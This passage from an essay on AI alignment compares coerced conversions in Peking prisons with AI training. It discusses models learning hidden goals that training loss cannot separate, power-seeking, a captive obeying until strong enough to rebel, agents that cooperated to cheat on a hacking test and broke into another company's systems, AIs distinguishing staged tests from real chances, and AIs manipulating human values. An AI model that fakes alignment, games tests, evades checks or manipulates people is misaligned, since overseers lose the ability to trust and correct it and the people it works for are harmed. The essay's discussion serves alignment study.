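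Byrnes also gives a reason to think that part of the difference is in the mind. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes the brain as having a built-in reward function, in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are dozens of other drives. He thinks most people are kind largely because of such drives, and that saying parents shape children into kind adults is nearly as absurd as saying they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts.

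If Byrnes is right, prison officials can teach a man new opinions but leave his innate drives as they were. After his release he still wants comfort and the approval of the people around him, who now disapprove of Communism. This fits the way most of the Peking conversions faded. But the difference is still partly one of access, because the officials had no means of changing the drives. Dopamine drugs affect the reward system, but nobody could adjust a chosen drive precisely. Byrnes estimates that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, and nobody knows what those lines are.

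### One behaviour, several motives

Even complete access to the weights would not guarantee that a model learned the intended value. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, gives the example of an AI that people train to make money legally and ethically. It steals from bank accounts, they catch it, and training punishes the theft. It might now have the goal "make money legally and ethically". Or it might have the goal "make money", plus a separate circuit that rejects some actions that look like stealing. Both versions behave identically in training, so for every training example *x*,

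$$\text{action}_1(x) = \text{action}_2(x), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad L_1 = L_2$$

Both versions have the same loss, so the examples don't steer training toward either one. The difference might appear later, when the second AI finds that it can pay somebody else to steal. Barnett and Gillen compare the circuit to a fear of heights, which most people would try to overcome if it seriously got in the way of what they wanted.

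Training can also give an AI motives that nobody intended, because they helped it do its task. An AI that runs a factory does better if it has influence over the employees, so training might teach it to value power over people for its own sake. The effect could be too small to notice until someone offered the AI much more power.

Equal loss doesn't make the two versions equally likely, because training finds some solutions more easily than others. Barnett and Gillen accept this, and expect training to get simple goals right more often than complicated ones. Pope, in his reply to Soares, argues that human values are easy for a model to learn and to use in making decisions. He therefore expects an AI to become aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay is less sure, and gives the example of an AI that knows people press a thumbs-up button when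 they are happy with its answers. The two always go together in training, and "get people to press the button" seems about as simple a goal as "make people happy".

That disagreement is about which motives training favours, and experiments can help settle it. The results so far are not very reassuring. Training on insecure code gave some models a generally malicious character, and mixing in good recipes produced a model that gave harmful advice mainly about the sea.

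The same problem would arise with a human brain. If the Peking officials had been able to adjust a prisoner's every synapse until his confessions were flawless, they might have produced either a sincere Communist or a brilliant liar. Perfect access would have given them the behaviour they wanted, but they would still have needed a way to distinguish internalisation from compliance.

### The captive and the demons

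The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, expects developers to solve these problems as they arise. He sees no basic difference between training an AI to write code and training it not to kill everyone. He compares developers' work to aviation safety, where nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue makes an engine fail, engineers start inspecting engines for it.

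Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered in 2026 with a thought experiment about Decker himself. Decker falls into Hell, where demons enslave him to do their clerical work. Few are as clever as he is, and all are extremely slow. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he stops doing both. Then he learns that they plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. When he asks several demons whether they are worried about a revolt, they tell him that he hasn't tried to escape for months and that they will beat any copies that cause new problems. He points out that slaves who obey while they are weak may rebel once they are strong. A demon hits him for thinking that way and considers the matter closed.

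This is right as a point about evidence. The captive's good behaviour is compliance in Kelman's sense, and he has the same reason to behave well whether or not he has come to love the demons. A commenter on Decker's post likewise argues that AI developers can't tell whether training has changed a model's goals or only taught it what the developers expect.

The best reply is that training changes the weights that produced the bad behaviour, while the demons can't edit the captive's brain, so his wish to be free survives every beating. He also had that wish before they caught him, but a model has no earlier life to long for, since all its preferences came from training. If the demons could have edited the captive's brain from the start, he might never have wanted to leave.

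Alexander anticipates part of this reply and thinks it goes beyond the evidence. Nobody knows in detail what punishment in training does to a model. A child who is punished for stealing biscuits may come to respect the rules, or may just learn not to get caught. Alexander also points to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking problems. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated to cheat and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. At least one of the models involved had gone through alignment training. But he adds that bad habits from this kind of training don't immediately spread to very different situations, according to a small but growing literature. The incident is good evidence that the training had not made honesty reliable, but weaker evidence that the models had a lasting wish of their own, like the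 captive's wish to be free, because they were trying to do well on the test they had been given.

The demons also never tried the obvious experiment of putting one copy in a fake world, letting him believe he was strong enough to rebel, and watching what he did. Developers can do this with models as often as they like. Soares doubts that it will work on very capable AIs, because he expects them to find many ways of telling real opportunities from staged ones. If he is right, developers will lose much of the benefit of having copies once AIs become very capable, which is when they need it most.

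### Can people be given any values at all?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, starts from the opposite view of human beings. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* assumes that drugs, brain surgery, extreme propaganda and other methods can give people "any (or almost any)" set of values. Armstrong offers no evidence for this assumption, because he is interested in what would follow from it. An AI told to satisfy human preferences might find it easier to change them. It could turn someone into an engineered fanatic, who wants one thing that the AI can easily supply, or into a yes-man, who agrees to whatever the AI suggests.

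Armstrong looked for a way to detect such manipulation. If a small change in the AI's goals would lead it to produce people with very different values, it is probably steering them. This test would detect an AI that makes people into fanatics, since an AI with slightly different goals would make a different kind of fanatic. But it would miss an AI that makes people into yes-men, because yes-men would be useful to AIs with many different goals.

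The record does not support Armstrong's premise for any method people have used so far. Drugs have made people want things more or less strongly, but nobody has used one to install a chosen conviction. Lobotomy left many patients caring less about everything. Propaganda comes closest, because the Nazis produced some lifelong anti-Semites. But they did so by indoctrinating children, and most of those children did not grow up to be committed anti-Semites.

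Coercion has been much better at producing something like yes-men. Prisoners in Peking confessed to whatever the officials wanted, and detainees in Xinjiang had to earn points for "ideological transformation" before they could go home. But Armstrong's yes-man would keep agreeing when nobody could punish him, whereas most of these people probably agreed only as long as they had to.

Armstrong could reply that a very capable AI would use the same tools better than any government has. It might well be more persuasive and could learn from far more attempts. With drugs and surgery, though, it would first have to discover how a brain stores a particular conviction, then find a way to change it without disturbing the rest.
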